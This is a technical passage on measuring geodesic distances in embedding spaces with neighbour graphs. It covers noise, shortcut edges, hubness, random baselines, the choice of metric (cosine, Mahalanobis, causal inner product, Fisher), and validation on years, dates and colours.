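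In a dense region, a point's k nearest neighbours are close to it, so each hop is short. Suppose one part of a flat sheet is 16 times as dense as the rest. The circle that holds a point's k nearest neighbours there has a sixteenth of the area and so a quarter of the radius, and crossing the region takes four times as many hops as covering the same distance elsewhere. A detour through the sparse part can be almost four times as long and still use fewer hops.

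In their simulation, Alamgir and von Luxburg placed 2,000 points in two dense squares with a sparse region around them, linked each point to its 10 nearest neighbours and ran Isomap on the hop counts. The resulting map enlarged the squares and compressed the space between them. In embeddings, the dense regions are often the groups themselves. Routes that avoid dense regions will tend to leave a group even if its members form a convex patch, so containment will be too low.

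Giving links their Euclidean lengths removes this bias in the limit, which is why the procedure described earlier includes that step. Squared lengths create the opposite bias. Four hops of a quarter of the distance then add up to only a quarter of the length of one long hop, so shortest paths favour dense regions, where short hops are available. One minus the cosine has the same effect for vectors of length one, because it equals half the squared distance. The bias from counting hops weakens as the intrinsic dimension rises, because of the exponent 1/d. In 20 dimensions, crossing a region 16 times as dense takes only 15% more hops.

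### Noise and shortcut edges

The theorem assumes that the points lie exactly on the manifold. Balasubramanian and Schwartz (2002), in *The Isomap Algorithm and Topological Stability*, tested Isomap on points that do not. They added random noise to each coordinate of the 1,000 Swiss roll points, with a standard deviation of 2% of the shortest side of the box enclosing the data. Isomap produced a badly folded map with ε = 5, the same radius that had worked on the clean data. They pointed out that a single false link can change many distances at once. On the ten-point arc with k = 2, adding only one link, between the two ends, changes the route for the 10 most distant of the 45 pairs.

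Isomap's inventors replied to Balasubramanian and Schwartz that the radius was at fault, and showed that any radius from 3.5 to 4.6 gave a good map of the noisy data. Noise that moves each point by at most c can bring two folds closer by 2c, so the largest safe radius shrinks by 2c. By their analysis, 1,000 points can tolerate noise of up to about 12% of the distance between folds, and 2,000 points about 20%, because a denser sample allows shorter links.

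Both sides had a point. A suitable radius existed, but Balasubramanian and Schwartz had argued that finding it requires knowing the shape that the method is supposed to discover. The reply's practical test is to try many radii and choose one from a range in which few points are disconnected and a flat map reproduces the graph distances well. This works for the Swiss roll, which flattens into two dimensions. A cloud of embeddings may not flatten into any small number of dimensions, in which case the test cannot identify a suitable radius.

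Noise has a second effect in spaces of thousands of dimensions. If each of D coordinates has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the expected squared distance between two points becomes

(true distance)² + 2Dσ²

The Swiss roll has D = 3 coordinates, but for an activation with 4,096, even σ = 0.01 adds 0.82 to every squared distance. This noise doubles the distance between neighbouring months on the circle of twelve months, from 0.52 to 1.04, but increases the distance between January and July only from 2.00 to 2.20. The route between them through neighbouring months has six links and becomes 6.26 long, so the stretch rises from 1.55 to 2.85. Noise can lower stretch by creating shortcut edges or raise it by lengthening every short link.

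### The cost of dimension

Sampling becomes harder with every dimension of the manifold. Spread evenly over a square, 2,000 points give about 45 along each side, since 45 × 45 is roughly 2,000. In 20 dimensions they give only about 1.5 per axis, which is not enough to place one at each end, and having ten per axis would require 10²⁰ points.

The number of points needed to recover a shape depends on its intrinsic dimension, not on the number of coordinates. A circle formed by the twelve months needs few points even in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A varied collection of sentences needs more, because the sentences differ in topic, tone, grammar, length and much else, and each independent kind of variation adds a dimension.

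Tenenbaum and colleagues warned in the original Isomap paper that the sample needed for extreme shapes or uneven sampling "may be impractically large". Their note on the proof, reproduced in Capel's lecture slides *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, includes a formula for a sufficient number of points. For a sheet of area 1 whose tightest bend has a radius of 1 and whose folds are at least 1 apart, the formula gives about 25,000 points to estimate distances within about 10% with 95% probability. For a four-dimensional manifold of volume 1 with the same bends, it gives about 190 million. Isomap's results with 698 pictures of a face show that far fewer points can be enough for a simple shape, but the guarantee does not cover samples that small.

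The number of points needed to improve an estimate grows in the same way. *Minimax Estimation of Distances on a Surface and Minimax Manifold Learning* (Arias-Castro and Chau, 2020) combines the two inequalities above. With the best choice of radius, the bound on the relative error is proportional to g^(2/3). For random samples, g is roughly proportional to (log n / n)^(1/d). Halving the error bound therefore takes about 2^(1.5d) times as many points, if we ignore the logarithm.

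They also show that a better method exists in principle. It covers the manifold with small flat patches and measures distances across them, which reduces the error to the order of g². No method can improve on that rate in general. However, the construction in their proof is not practical to compute.

| Intrinsic dimension | Points per axis in a sample of 2,000 | Extra data to halve the error bound, neighbour graph | Extra data to halve it, best possible rate |
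|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 8 times | 2 times |
| 4 | 6.7 | 64 times | 4 times |
| 10 | 2.1 | 33,000 times | 32 times |
| 20 | 1.5 | 1.1 billion times | 1,000 times |

The last column shows that neighbour graphs are only part of the reason so much data is needed. In 20 dimensions, even an ideal method would need a thousand times as much data to halve its error.

### Nearly equal distances and hubs

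In many dimensions, a point's nearest neighbours can also be far away. Suppose 2,000 points fill a cube evenly. A smaller cube that holds 10 of them needs a side 7% as long as the full cube's in two dimensions, but 77% as long in 20 dimensions. The ten nearest neighbours are then spread over most of the cube's width, so links between them cannot be short relative to the bends of a manifold.

At the same time, all distances become similar. If the points come from a normal distribution with d independent coordinates of equal variance, the squared distance between two of them is a sum of d independent terms. Its average grows in proportion to d, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √d. The standard deviation of the distance is then about 0.7/√d of its average, which is 16% in 20 dimensions, 7% in 100 and 2% in 1,000.

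The coordinates of real embeddings are correlated and have unequal variances, so the effective number of dimensions is lower than the number of coordinates. For normally distributed data, one can replace d in the formula with (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ's are the variances along the principal axes. If a few directions account for most of the variance, distances still vary quite a lot even with thousands of coordinates.

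When distances are nearly equal, small advantages decide who is whose neighbour. The average squared distance from a point x to all the points in the cloud is

‖x − μ‖² + V

where μ is the centre of the cloud and V is the sum of the variances of all coordinates. Points nearer the centre are therefore closer to everyone. Radovanović and colleagues described the consequence in 2010 under the name "hubness": a few points, the hubs, appear among the nearest neighbours of very many others, while many points appear on hardly any list.

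The effect can be large. With 2,000 points drawn from a normal distribution in very many dimensions and k = 10, points appear on 10 neighbour lists on average. A calculation from the distribution of distances gives fewer than two lists for a point at a typical distance from the centre, and about 80 for a point whose squared distance from the centre is two standard deviations below average. For embeddings of length one, the hubs are the vectors closest to the average direction.

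Hubs affect all four geometric measures. Many routes pass through them, so the labels of a few points can influence the containment of many groups, and the stretch of many pairs depends on a few links. Walks also tend to reach hubs. Coherence counts every link to a hub, which gives the hub's label too much weight. If two points are linked only when each is among the other's k nearest neighbours, no point has more than k links, but many points have very few or none.

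### The stretch of data without any structure

We can use these facts to roughly predict the stretch of random points in many dimensions. Suppose first that every pair of points is the same distance L apart. A route with h links then has length hL, and the straight line between its ends has length L, so its stretch is h, the number of hops.

To estimate the number of hops between two points, let c be the average number of links per point. If two points are linked whenever either lists the other among its k neighbours, c lies between k, when all neighbour relations are mutual, and 2k, when none are. Assume that a point's neighbours are no more likely than other points to be linked to each other, and that no point has far more links than the rest. One hop then reaches about c points, two hops reach up to about c² more, and so on. With 2,000 points and c = 20, one hop reaches 20 points, two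 hops reach about 340 more, allowing for overlaps, and three hops reach nearly all the others. The average number of hops between two points is then about 2.8.

| Number of points | k | Average hops if no links are mutual (c = 2k) | Average hops if all are mutual (c = k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 2,000 | 30 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 3.4 | 4.4 |

Two corrections lower the predicted stretch. First, distances are not exactly equal, and links join the closest pairs. For 2,000 normally distributed points in 100 dimensions with k = 10, links are about a fifth shorter than the average distance, which reduces the predicted stretch to between 2.3 and 3.0. In 1,000 dimensions, they are only about 6% shorter. Second, hubs shorten many routes, because two points that link to the same hub are two hops apart. The derivation fails in few dimensions, where a point's neighbours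 are usually neighbours of each other and routes need many more hops.

Random points should therefore give a mean stretch of 2 or 3, even without a manifold. For k = 30, the same calculation in 100 dimensions gives 1.8 to 2.2. Zhao's means for BGE at the same two values of k, 2.36 and 1.82, fall within these ranges. The calculation assumes 2,000 points and 100 effective dimensions, which may not match Zhao's data, so the agreement may be partly luck. Still, values of this size cannot count as evidence of curvature until someone has compared them with random points under the same conditions.

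### Remedies and their limits

The easiest check is to repeat the analysis with different values of k. A sudden drop in distances, like the fall from 4.73 to 1.30 on the arc between k = 2 and k = 3, suggests that the larger k added either a shortcut edge or a genuine connection that was missing before. A conclusion that holds over a wide range of k does not depend on one particular value. This stability is limited evidence, though, because random points also give smoothly changing values. If the sample is so noisy that every connected graph contains shortcuts, the analysis will give the same wrong answer for all the values of k.

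Subsampling repeats the calculation on random subsets, such as half of the points. It can reveal that a result depends on a few hubs or bridges, since some subsets will leave them out. If distances change a great deal when the sample is halved, they had not converged. But in many dimensions, a small change doesn't show that they had converged, because halving the sample barely changes the spacing between points. In 20 dimensions, the spacing increases by only 3.5%. In the random graph with k = 10 and no mutual links, going from 2,000 points to 1,000 changes the average number of hops only from 2.8 to 2.7, so random data would easily pass this test.

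A third approach is to remove suspicious links. Cukierski and Foran used betweenness to identify them. Other methods check whether the two ends of a link share neighbours, which is usual for nearby points on a manifold but not for the ends of a shortcut. Pruning can show that a result holds without its most doubtful links, but it can't distinguish a shortcut from a real connection through a thinly sampled region, and any fixed cut-off will miss shortcuts that fall just on the safe side of it. Removing links can only lengthen routes, so pruning also raises stretch, and the baseline needs to be pruned in the same way.

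The number of links can also vary from place to place, as in the adaptive graph that Giesen and Wagner designed in *Shape Dimension and Intrinsic Metric from Samples of Manifolds*. This helps with uneven sampling, but their upper limit on the number of links still grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension until it reaches the number of all pairs, at which point every stretch would be 1.

Differences in density require a matched comparison. Suppose routes within one group have lower containment than routes within another. The researcher can measure the distance from each point to its k-th nearest neighbour, which is small in dense regions, and compare only groups or pairs with similar distances. If the difference in containment disappears, density was enough to explain it. If it remains, density alone does not explain it, but noise, hubs or the shape of the boundary still might. Matching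 also depends on the accuracy of the density estimate, which becomes unreliable in many dimensions.

The most direct way to interpret high stretch is to compare it with the stretch of random points. The normally distributed points described earlier are suitable if their graph uses the same linking rule and pruning as the graph of the embeddings. If the embeddings have about the same stretch as these points, that stretch is not evidence of a curved shape. The embeddings may still lie on a curved manifold that the sample is too sparse to reveal.

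A clear difference from the baseline shows that the embeddings are not normally distributed. Curvature would explain this, but so would other features. A flat sheet with a large hole has a high stretch because routes between opposite sides must go round the hole. Separate clusters joined by a few points can have the same effect. To distinguish these cases from a curved manifold, the researcher needs either a concept whose true shape is known or a baseline that also reproduces the holes and clusters.

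## How the choice of distance changes the answer

A comparison with random points also depends on the distance measure. Most of the calculations so far used the Euclidean distance between raw embeddings, but several alternatives can select different neighbours.

### Three points, two graphs

Suppose point A is at (0, 0), B is at (4, 0) and C is at (1, 6), and each point is linked to its nearest neighbour. A and B are 4 apart, A and C 6.08, and B and C 6.71, so the links are A–B and A–C. Dividing every vertical coordinate by 6 moves C to (1, 1). A and C are then 1.41 apart, B and C 3.16, and A and B still 4, so the links become A–C and B–C. If A and B have the same label and C has a different one, every measure changes.

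| Measure | Original points | Vertical axis divided by 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour of A | B | C |
| Coherence | 50% | 0% |
| Stretch between A and B | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| Containment between A and B | 1 | 0 |
| Greedy walk from A | A, B | A, C, B |

For a map, one could check whether both axes are in kilometres. The coordinates of an embedding have no units, so nothing comparable shows which version is right. Most of the distances below have the form

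d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ M (x − y))

where M is a table of weights. For Euclidean distance, M has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Dividing the vertical axis by 6 is the same as changing its weight from 1 to 1/36.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, classify measures by which changes of coordinates leave them unchanged. Rotating, shifting or uniformly enlarging the cloud does not affect estimates of intrinsic dimension or the choice of nearest neighbours, but rescaling a single axis can change both. The same is true of coherence, stretch and containment. Linear probes are more robust. If the vertical axis shrinks by a factor of 6, the probe's weight for it grows by a factor of 6 and the predictions stay the same, unless the researcher penalises large weights during training. A constant offset between words also stays constant when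 an axis is rescaled, but the nearest word, which the analogy test finds in its last step, can change.

### Euclidean and cosine distance

Euclidean distance requires no estimates from the data and weights all coordinates equally, but coordinates with a large variance contribute most of the distance, whether or not they affect the model's output. Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the vectors, which helps when length reflects something irrelevant, such as how common a word is. But it depends on the scale of each coordinate and on where the origin is.

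Many recommendation systems, for example, give each user and each item a vector and predict a rating from the dot product of the user's vector and the item's. Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. If we multiply the first coordinate of every item by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every user by 3, all predicted ratings stay the same, but the items become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. If we instead divide the items' first coordinate by 3 and multiply the users' by 3, the ratings again stay the same, but the cosine becomes −0.8. Steck and colleagues showed in 2024 that training does not determine this scaling in some models of this kind, so the cosines between their items can be arbitrary.

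### Anisotropy and dominant dimensions

Embeddings from language models often point in similar directions, so even unrelated inputs have a high cosine. Researchers call this anisotropy. A single coordinate can cause it. If one of 1,001 coordinates equals 30 for every input, and the other 1,000 vary independently around 0 with a variance of 1, then two inputs have a dot product of about 900 and squared lengths of about 1,900. Their cosine is typically about 0.47.

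Centring, which means subtracting the average embedding from every point, brings this average cosine down to 0 and leaves Euclidean distances unchanged. It doesn't help if the dominant coordinate varies. If that coordinate has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 30, its contribution to the dot product has a standard deviation of 900, against 32 for the other thousand coordinates together. Cosine similarity then depends almost entirely on whether two inputs have the same sign in that coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel reported in 2021 that a few dominant dimensions control cosine similarity in language models. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation removes this dominance.

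Researchers disagree about whether anisotropy is a defect. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, note that it was first seen as one because it makes similarities less informative. Later work found that some measures of anisotropy are unreliable and that a perfectly even spread can be incompatible with clusters. Concentration in a few directions may help a model generalise, but the dominant directions may reflect syntax and word frequency more than meaning.

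Bernas and colleagues also argue that word frequency can hide curvature. For nearby points on a curved surface, the straight-line distance t and the distance r along the surface are related by

t² ≈ r² − κ²r⁴/12

where κ is the curvature. On a circle of radius one, the straight line is 4% shorter than the arc when r is 1, but only 0.04% shorter when r is 0.1. A sample crowded around a few places therefore looks flat.

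To test whether frequent words are crowded in this way, they followed each token's input vector through training and measured its average distance from its mean position. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, this distance had a correlation of about −0.5 with the logarithm of the token's frequency, so frequent tokens tended to move less. In two EuroBERT models, the correlations were only about −0.2 and 0.1. The evidence is indirect because it measures movement during training, whereas a sample of activations contains variation between contexts.

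### Whitening and Mahalanobis distance

Dividing by standard deviations leaves correlations in place. If ten coordinates carry nearly the same information, that information still counts ten times. Mahalanobis distance corrects for both variance and correlation:

d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. Whitening applies the same correction to the points themselves. It subtracts the average and multiplies by Σ^(−1/2), after which every direction has a variance of 1 and ordinary Euclidean distances equal the Mahalanobis distances between the original points.

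The main attraction is that the coordinates no longer matter. Multiplying all embeddings by an invertible matrix A turns Σ into AΣAᵀ, and for any difference Δ between two points the A's cancel:

(AΔ)ᵀ (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ (AΔ) = Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ

Dividing one axis by 6 would therefore change nothing.

This robustness can remove the information that the researcher wants. If we whiten A, B and C with their own covariance, they form an equilateral triangle, so no point has a single nearest neighbour. The same happens to any n points that span n − 1 dimensions. A typical sample of 2,000 activations with 4,096 coordinates would become 2,000 equidistant points. Σ has no inverse in this case, so the researcher would have to use a substitute that leaves out the directions in which the activations don't vary. Yao and colleagues cite a related result by Kornblith and others that a similarity measure unaffected by all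 invertible linear changes cannot distinguish two models' activations if there are at least as many coordinates as inputs.

Larger samples avoid this extreme, but whitening still gives a direction of pure noise the same weight as any other. It also raises the effective number of dimensions to the number of coordinates. For 4,096 normally distributed coordinates, the standard deviation of the distances would be only 1.1% of their average, which makes hubs more likely. Researchers can keep only the directions with the largest variances and whiten those, but the result then depends on how many they keep and, again, on the original scale of the coordinates.

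Discarding the low-variance directions may also discard meaning. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) reports that in most of the language models it tested, word meanings lie in these directions, while the high-variance ones carry mainly syntactic information.

### The causal inner product

Another approach derives the distance from the model's output layer. A language model gives each possible next word y a probability proportional to exp(h · γ(y)), where h is the final activation and γ(y) is the word's output vector. For any invertible matrix A, replacing every γ(y) with Aγ(y) and every h with (A⁻¹)ᵀh leaves the dot products, and therefore the probabilities, unchanged. Training depends on these vectors only through the probabilities. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) conclude that training does not single out any inner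 product (the rule that defines lengths and angles), so there is no obvious reason why Euclidean angles should be meaningful.

They propose to choose one by a principle: concepts that can vary freely of each other should be at right angles. English–French and male–female are such a pair, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They also assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept reveals little about the value of the other. One inner product that fits is

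⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

where a and b are directions in the space of output vectors, and Cov(γ) is the covariance of these vectors across the vocabulary. They call it the causal inner product. It amounts to whitening, but with a covariance that comes from the model instead of a dataset. The principle leaves one free number per coordinate, and Park and colleagues set all of them to 1 without claiming a reason for that choice.

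"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested an inner product based on Cov(γ)⁻¹, the inverse covariance of the unembedding vectors, on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Under this inner product, most pairs of concepts were nearly at right angles, while related ones, such as pairs of languages, formed visible groups. Adding Cov(γ)⁻¹ times the male–female direction to the final activation made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but did not change "King" relative to "king". After "Long live the", the largest addition pushed "king" out of the five most likely words.

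The right angles may be weak evidence, though. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that they appear "practically everywhere", even where they should not. Its criticism also covers the sequel by Park et al., *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which applies the approach to more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. Yao and colleagues cite a similar objection by Golechha and others, that whitening and high dimension can each produce near-right angles without any learned structure.

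The intervention doesn't fully answer this objection. The log-odds between two words is h · (γ(y₁) − γ(y₂)), so adding Cov(γ)⁻¹a to h changes it by exactly ⟨a, γ(y₁) − γ(y₂)⟩. Finding that "King" did not become more likely relative to "king" is therefore just another way of measuring the right angle between gender and capitalisation.

Two further results count against treating the causal inner product as the natural geometry. *Concepts Whisper* used it to align representation spaces, but the directions it picks out brought no measurable improvement across 17 models and four language pairs in a test that controlled for their variances. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that linear representation alone doesn't determine the angles between concepts. A concept's direction can be almost perpendicular to the probe that reads it, unless both vectors have lengths close to 1. Park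 and colleagues also do not address intermediate layers, although many studies of neighbourhoods and paths use activations from those layers.

### Measuring a step by its effect on the output

The distances so far use the same weights everywhere. A pullback metric lets them vary from place to place, by measuring a small step δ according to how much it changes a later result f(h), such as the network's output:

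‖f(h + δ) − f(h)‖² ≈ δᵀ JᵀJ δ

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f at h. The weights are M = JᵀJ, and the length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its small steps.

When the output is a set of probabilities, the usual choice is the Fisher metric. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, derives it for a language model's final activation. Written as a sum over possible next words, it is

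G(h) = Σ p(y) (γ(y) − γ̄)(γ(y) − γ̄)ᵀ

where p(y) is the probability of y given h, and γ̄ is the average output vector weighted by these probabilities. G(h) is thus the covariance of the output vectors, with likely words counting more.

In a model with only two words, where one has probability p, the length of a step δ is √(p(1 − p)) · |δ · (γ₁ − γ₂)|. The same step is about five times as long where the words are equally likely as where one has a probability of 99%, because the step hardly changes the probabilities when one word is nearly certain. A step perpendicular to γ₁ − γ₂ has zero length.

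The Fisher metric agrees with the causal inner product when every word in the vocabulary is equally likely, and differs from it otherwise. When the probabilities are equal, G(h) is Cov(γ). The causal inner product uses the same matrix for final activations, because activations rescale in the opposite way to output vectors.

The Fisher metric depends only on probabilities, so it is unaffected by the change of coordinates that undermines Euclidean distance. However, it ignores everything that has no immediate effect on the output. Two contexts that both almost certainly continue with "the" can be close together even if the rest of each sentence would be completely different. Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, call the resulting geometry "troublesome" for classifiers whose activations have collapsed onto one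 point per class. Calculating the metric at an intermediate layer also requires the derivatives of all the layers that follow.

Yu and colleagues compared a pullback metric with cosine similarity on a task with known answers. They trained pairs of autoencoders with different random starting weights. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. They then tried to match 10,000 test images between the two sets of codes, using only each image's distances to a few known pairs. On all three image collections, the pullback metric, which measures distances through the reconstructed images, gave better matches than cosine similarity.

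However, they added up the changes in the reconstructed image along the straight line between two codes, rather than searching for the shortest path (the geodesic). On 100 images from each of two collections, these lengths ranked pairs in almost the same order as true geodesic lengths did (rank correlations of 0.99 and 1.00). The experiment therefore supports measuring steps by their effect on the output, but gives little evidence that the choice of path matters.

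### Location encoders

Places on Earth have true distances that we can compare with distances between their embeddings, which sentences lack. Cao and Mai (2026), in *Tissot indicatrix for location encoders*, studied location encoders, which are networks that turn a latitude and longitude into an embedding. These networks learn, for example, to match places with photographs or to predict which species live there. Cao and Mai examined 13 trained encoders from five families using the Tissot indicatrix, which cartographers use to show how a map distorts small circles. The procedure has four steps.

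1. Calculate the embedding of a location and of 32 points on a small circle around it.
2. For each direction θ, divide the change in the embedding by the distance on the ground. This gives a rate of change s(θ).
3. Fit the squared rates with s²(θ) = a + b cos 2θ + c sin 2θ. (The fit also allows for differences between opposite directions, which the next step ignores.)
4. Convert a, b and c into a 2 × 2 matrix, which approximates the pullback metric at that location.

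The matrix is two-by-two, however many coordinates the embedding has, because there are only two independent directions on the ground. It defines an ellipse of places where the predicted change in the embedding is equal, and this ellipse is long in directions where the embedding changes slowly. The median ratio of the fastest to the slowest rate of change ranged from 1.43 to 4.88, depending on the encoder.

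They then checked whether the fitted metric predicts which places are neighbours in an encoder's embedding space. At each of 20 locations, they drew 400 random candidates within 1 km and found the 40 whose embeddings were closest to that of the location. They compared these with the 40 nearest under the fitted metric and the 40 geographically nearest. With 13 encoders and two modified versions, this gave 299 valid comparisons.

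| Rule for choosing 40 neighbours | Comparisons with exactly the same 40 as the embedding | Median overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted metric | 265 | 100% |
| Geographic distance | 5 | 80% |
| Fitted metric, random orientation (average) | 12.3 | 76% |
| Metric from another location (average) | 2.1 | 78% |
| Fitted metric turned by 90° | 0 | 65% |

The bottom three rows are controls, which show that the metric must suit the location where it is used. An ellipse with the right shape but the wrong orientation overlaps less with the embedding's neighbours than a circle does.

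Some of the agreement is unsurprising, because Cao and Mai fitted the metric to the same encoder, although at other points, and any smooth function is approximately linear at close range. But the metric also worked beyond the range of the fit. Within 6 km, where the 40 neighbours typically extended eight times as far as the points used for the fit, it still selected the same set in 225 of 299 comparisons. Geographic distance again did so in 5.

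These results show that even an encoder whose only input is a location does not map equal geographic distances to equal embedding distances. This distortion isn't necessarily an error, since an elongated neighbourhood may reflect real differences in the environment, such as those between a coast and its hinterland. Cao and Mai did not test whether correcting it improves predictions.

They also found breaks that no local metric can describe. In one encoder, GeoCLIP, pairs of places about 20 cm apart on opposite sides of the 180° meridian have embeddings 1.04 to 1.30 apart, on a scale where the maximum is 2. A neighbour graph of these embeddings would probably lack links across the meridian, in which case the shortest routes between such places would go the long way round the world.

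### Is there a correct distance?

Park and colleagues look for an inner product that respects the structure of language. Mabrok considers the Fisher metric more meaningful than the Euclidean one because it reflects the model's output. Cao and Mai compare choosing a distance to choosing a map projection, since none suits every purpose. Yu and colleagues likewise find that different pullback metrics suit different tasks.

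Yao and colleagues propose a way to rule out some measures. If two settings of a network's weights compute exactly the same function but give a measure different values, the measure describes the weights and not the function. Attention layers compare "query" vectors with "key" vectors by their dot products. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix, and all keys by its inverse transpose, leaves every output of a standard attention layer unchanged but can change the cosines between keys, so those cosines are not a property of the function. KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosines, could therefore discard different tokens in two networks that behave identically without it. The same change does not affect the activations passed between layers, so it is not a reason to avoid measuring Euclidean distances there.

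Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of one trained set of weights is a fact about that network, but they ask for evidence that it recurs in other training runs before anyone generalises from it.

One can settle narrower questions by looking at a model's behaviour. If two distances give different answers about which of two activations is closer to a third, one can check which activation leads to outputs more like the third's. A steering experiment compares three metrics by their effects on a model, and a study of personas compares seven distances. Such a test should not use behaviour that is already part of a metric's definition. The Fisher metric, for example, measures small changes in next-word probabilities, so it is bound to predict them well. A fairer test would use later words, answers to questions or human ratings of similarity, and each of these might favour a different distance.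 Even a concept with an obvious order can have several reasonable distances. For example, one can space years evenly or logarithmically.

Without a behavioural test, researchers can choose several distances in advance and repeat the analysis with each, recomputing the null baseline every time. If a group is coherent under Euclidean distance but not after each coordinate is divided by its standard deviation, a few high-variance coordinates may explain the result. Agreement between two distances is weaker evidence when they are closely related, as Euclidean distance and cosine similarity are for embeddings of length one.

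## Tests on concepts whose true shape is known

For a few concepts, people agree on the right order and distances before anyone looks at a model. The year 1950 comes between 1949 and 1951, 31 December is one day from 1 January, and a line of 40 characters is ten characters shorter than a line of 50. If a neighbour graph puts such values in the wrong order, something is wrong with the graph or the embeddings. Years, dates, hues and counts also have an intrinsic dimension of one, so a few hundred examples can cover them densely.

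### From distances between values to lengths of paths

Modell and colleagues proposed a looser version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which a concept can trace a curve. They also worked out when the length of that curve is meaningful. They treat a concept as a set of values with a distance between each pair. The distance between two years is the difference in years, and the distance between two dates is the number of days between them, going the shorter way round the calendar. The theory applies to embeddings of length one, under two assumptions.

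1. Each value z has its own point φ(z), and a small change in z moves the point only slightly.
2. For values that are close together, cosine similarity depends only on the distance between them:

cos(φ(z), φ(z′)) = g(d(z, z′)²)

where d is the distance between the values and g is a smooth function that starts at 1 and falls as the distance grows.

Under the first assumption, a line of values becomes an unbroken curve that never crosses itself, and a cycle becomes a closed loop. The curve may bend and stretch in any way. Under the second assumption, equal small differences in value give equal cosines everywhere on the curve, so the curve cannot stretch unevenly. This assumption does not constrain the cosines between values that are far apart.

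From these assumptions they prove that

length of a path on the manifold = √(−2g′(0)) × length of the same path through the concept

where g′(0) is the slope of g at zero, a negative number. The proof starts from the fact that the squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice their cosine. For a short step, g(d²) is about 1 + g′(0)d², so

‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² ≈ −2g′(0) · d(z, z′)²

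The square root gives the length of the step. The error in each step shrinks faster than the step, so the total error approaches zero as the steps get shorter.

On the circle of twelve months, two months m apart have a cosine of cos(30° × m), and the factor √(−2g′(0)) is π/6, or 0.52 per month. A path across six months therefore has a length of 3.14, as in the earlier table.

Since the factor is the same for every path, the shortest path through the concept corresponds to the shortest path on the manifold. The two spaces are therefore isometric, meaning that their distances are the same up to a choice of unit. The theorem applies to exact curves and does not cover the errors of a neighbour graph.

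### Years, dates and colours

To study years, Modell and colleagues took activations from layer 7 of GPT-2 small for the tokens 1900 to 1999. An activation mixes many concepts, so they isolated the part related to years with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For dates and colours, they used OpenAI text embeddings of inputs such as "1st January" and of sentences that name a colour. They chose the smallest k that kept each graph connected.

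They first tested the order of the years. With k = 10, they ranked all points by their graph distance from the average point for 1900 and compared this ranking with calendar order. The Spearman correlation was above 0.99. The Kendall correlation was 0.97, so about 98.5% of pairs were in the right order.

A near-perfect order doesn't imply correct distances, since a curve that squeezed 1900 to 1989 into a tenth of its length would get the same score for order. Distances were tested by comparing the graph distance with the assumed distance for every pair of values.

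| Concept | Assumed distance | Fit with graph distance |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Difference in years | No regular linear relationship |
| Years | Difference in log(2019 − year) | Correlation 0.99 |
| Dates | Days apart, the shorter way round | Correlation 0.97 |
| Colours | Difference in hue, the shorter way round | "Weakly plausible" |

GPT-2 came out in 2019, and the logarithmic scale spreads out the years closest to that date. The step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901, and the curve reaches its halfway point only in 1970. Both scales put the years in the same order, so the ranking could not have distinguished the two scales.

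Dates show why the second assumption is only local. For dates far apart, distance along the graph matched the calendar, but cosine similarity did not.

These results depended on how the data were prepared. Modell and colleagues found that embeddings usually matched a simple distance only after being projected onto a few principal components, the directions with the largest variance. They doubt that the discarded components are mostly noise, because these often have clear structure too. A text embedding of "1st January" presumably reflects New Year's Day, winter and the wording of the date as well as its place in the year. For colours, the researchers also removed pale and very bright shades, names that did not obviously refer to a colour, and some outliers.

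They warn that shortcut edges can cause "enormous errors" in the estimated distances, and that researchers often have to prune the graph by hand. Manual pruning is feasible for dates, because a link between March and September is obviously suspicious.

### A distance chosen after seeing the data

The logarithmic scale was tried after the plain one had failed, which weakens the test. For any smooth curve that does not cross itself, replacing each value with its distance along the curve gives a scale that matches distances along the curve exactly. Some rescaling of the years was therefore bound to work, and the only question is whether a simple one does.

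Modell and colleagues' formula is logarithmic and has only one constant, which they took from the model's release date, so it leaves little room for adjustment. Researchers could test it on other models. If the same rule held for a model released in 2025, the last step of the century would be 4.7 times as long as the first, compared with 5.8 times for GPT-2.

A correlation of 0.97 for dates does not show, on its own, that the graph did better than straight lines would have. If the years followed the logarithmic scale exactly, their distances along the curve would still have a correlation of about 0.93 with plain differences in years. On a perfect circle, straight-line distances have a correlation of 0.98 with distances along the circle. Modell and colleagues assess cosine similarity with a different statistic, so the two results are not directly comparable.

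The pairs are also not independent. A hundred years give 4,950 pairs, but their distances along one curve are all sums of the same 99 steps. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports a related correlation between activations and behaviour, and leaves out pairs of points on the same stretch of curve because they would inflate the result.

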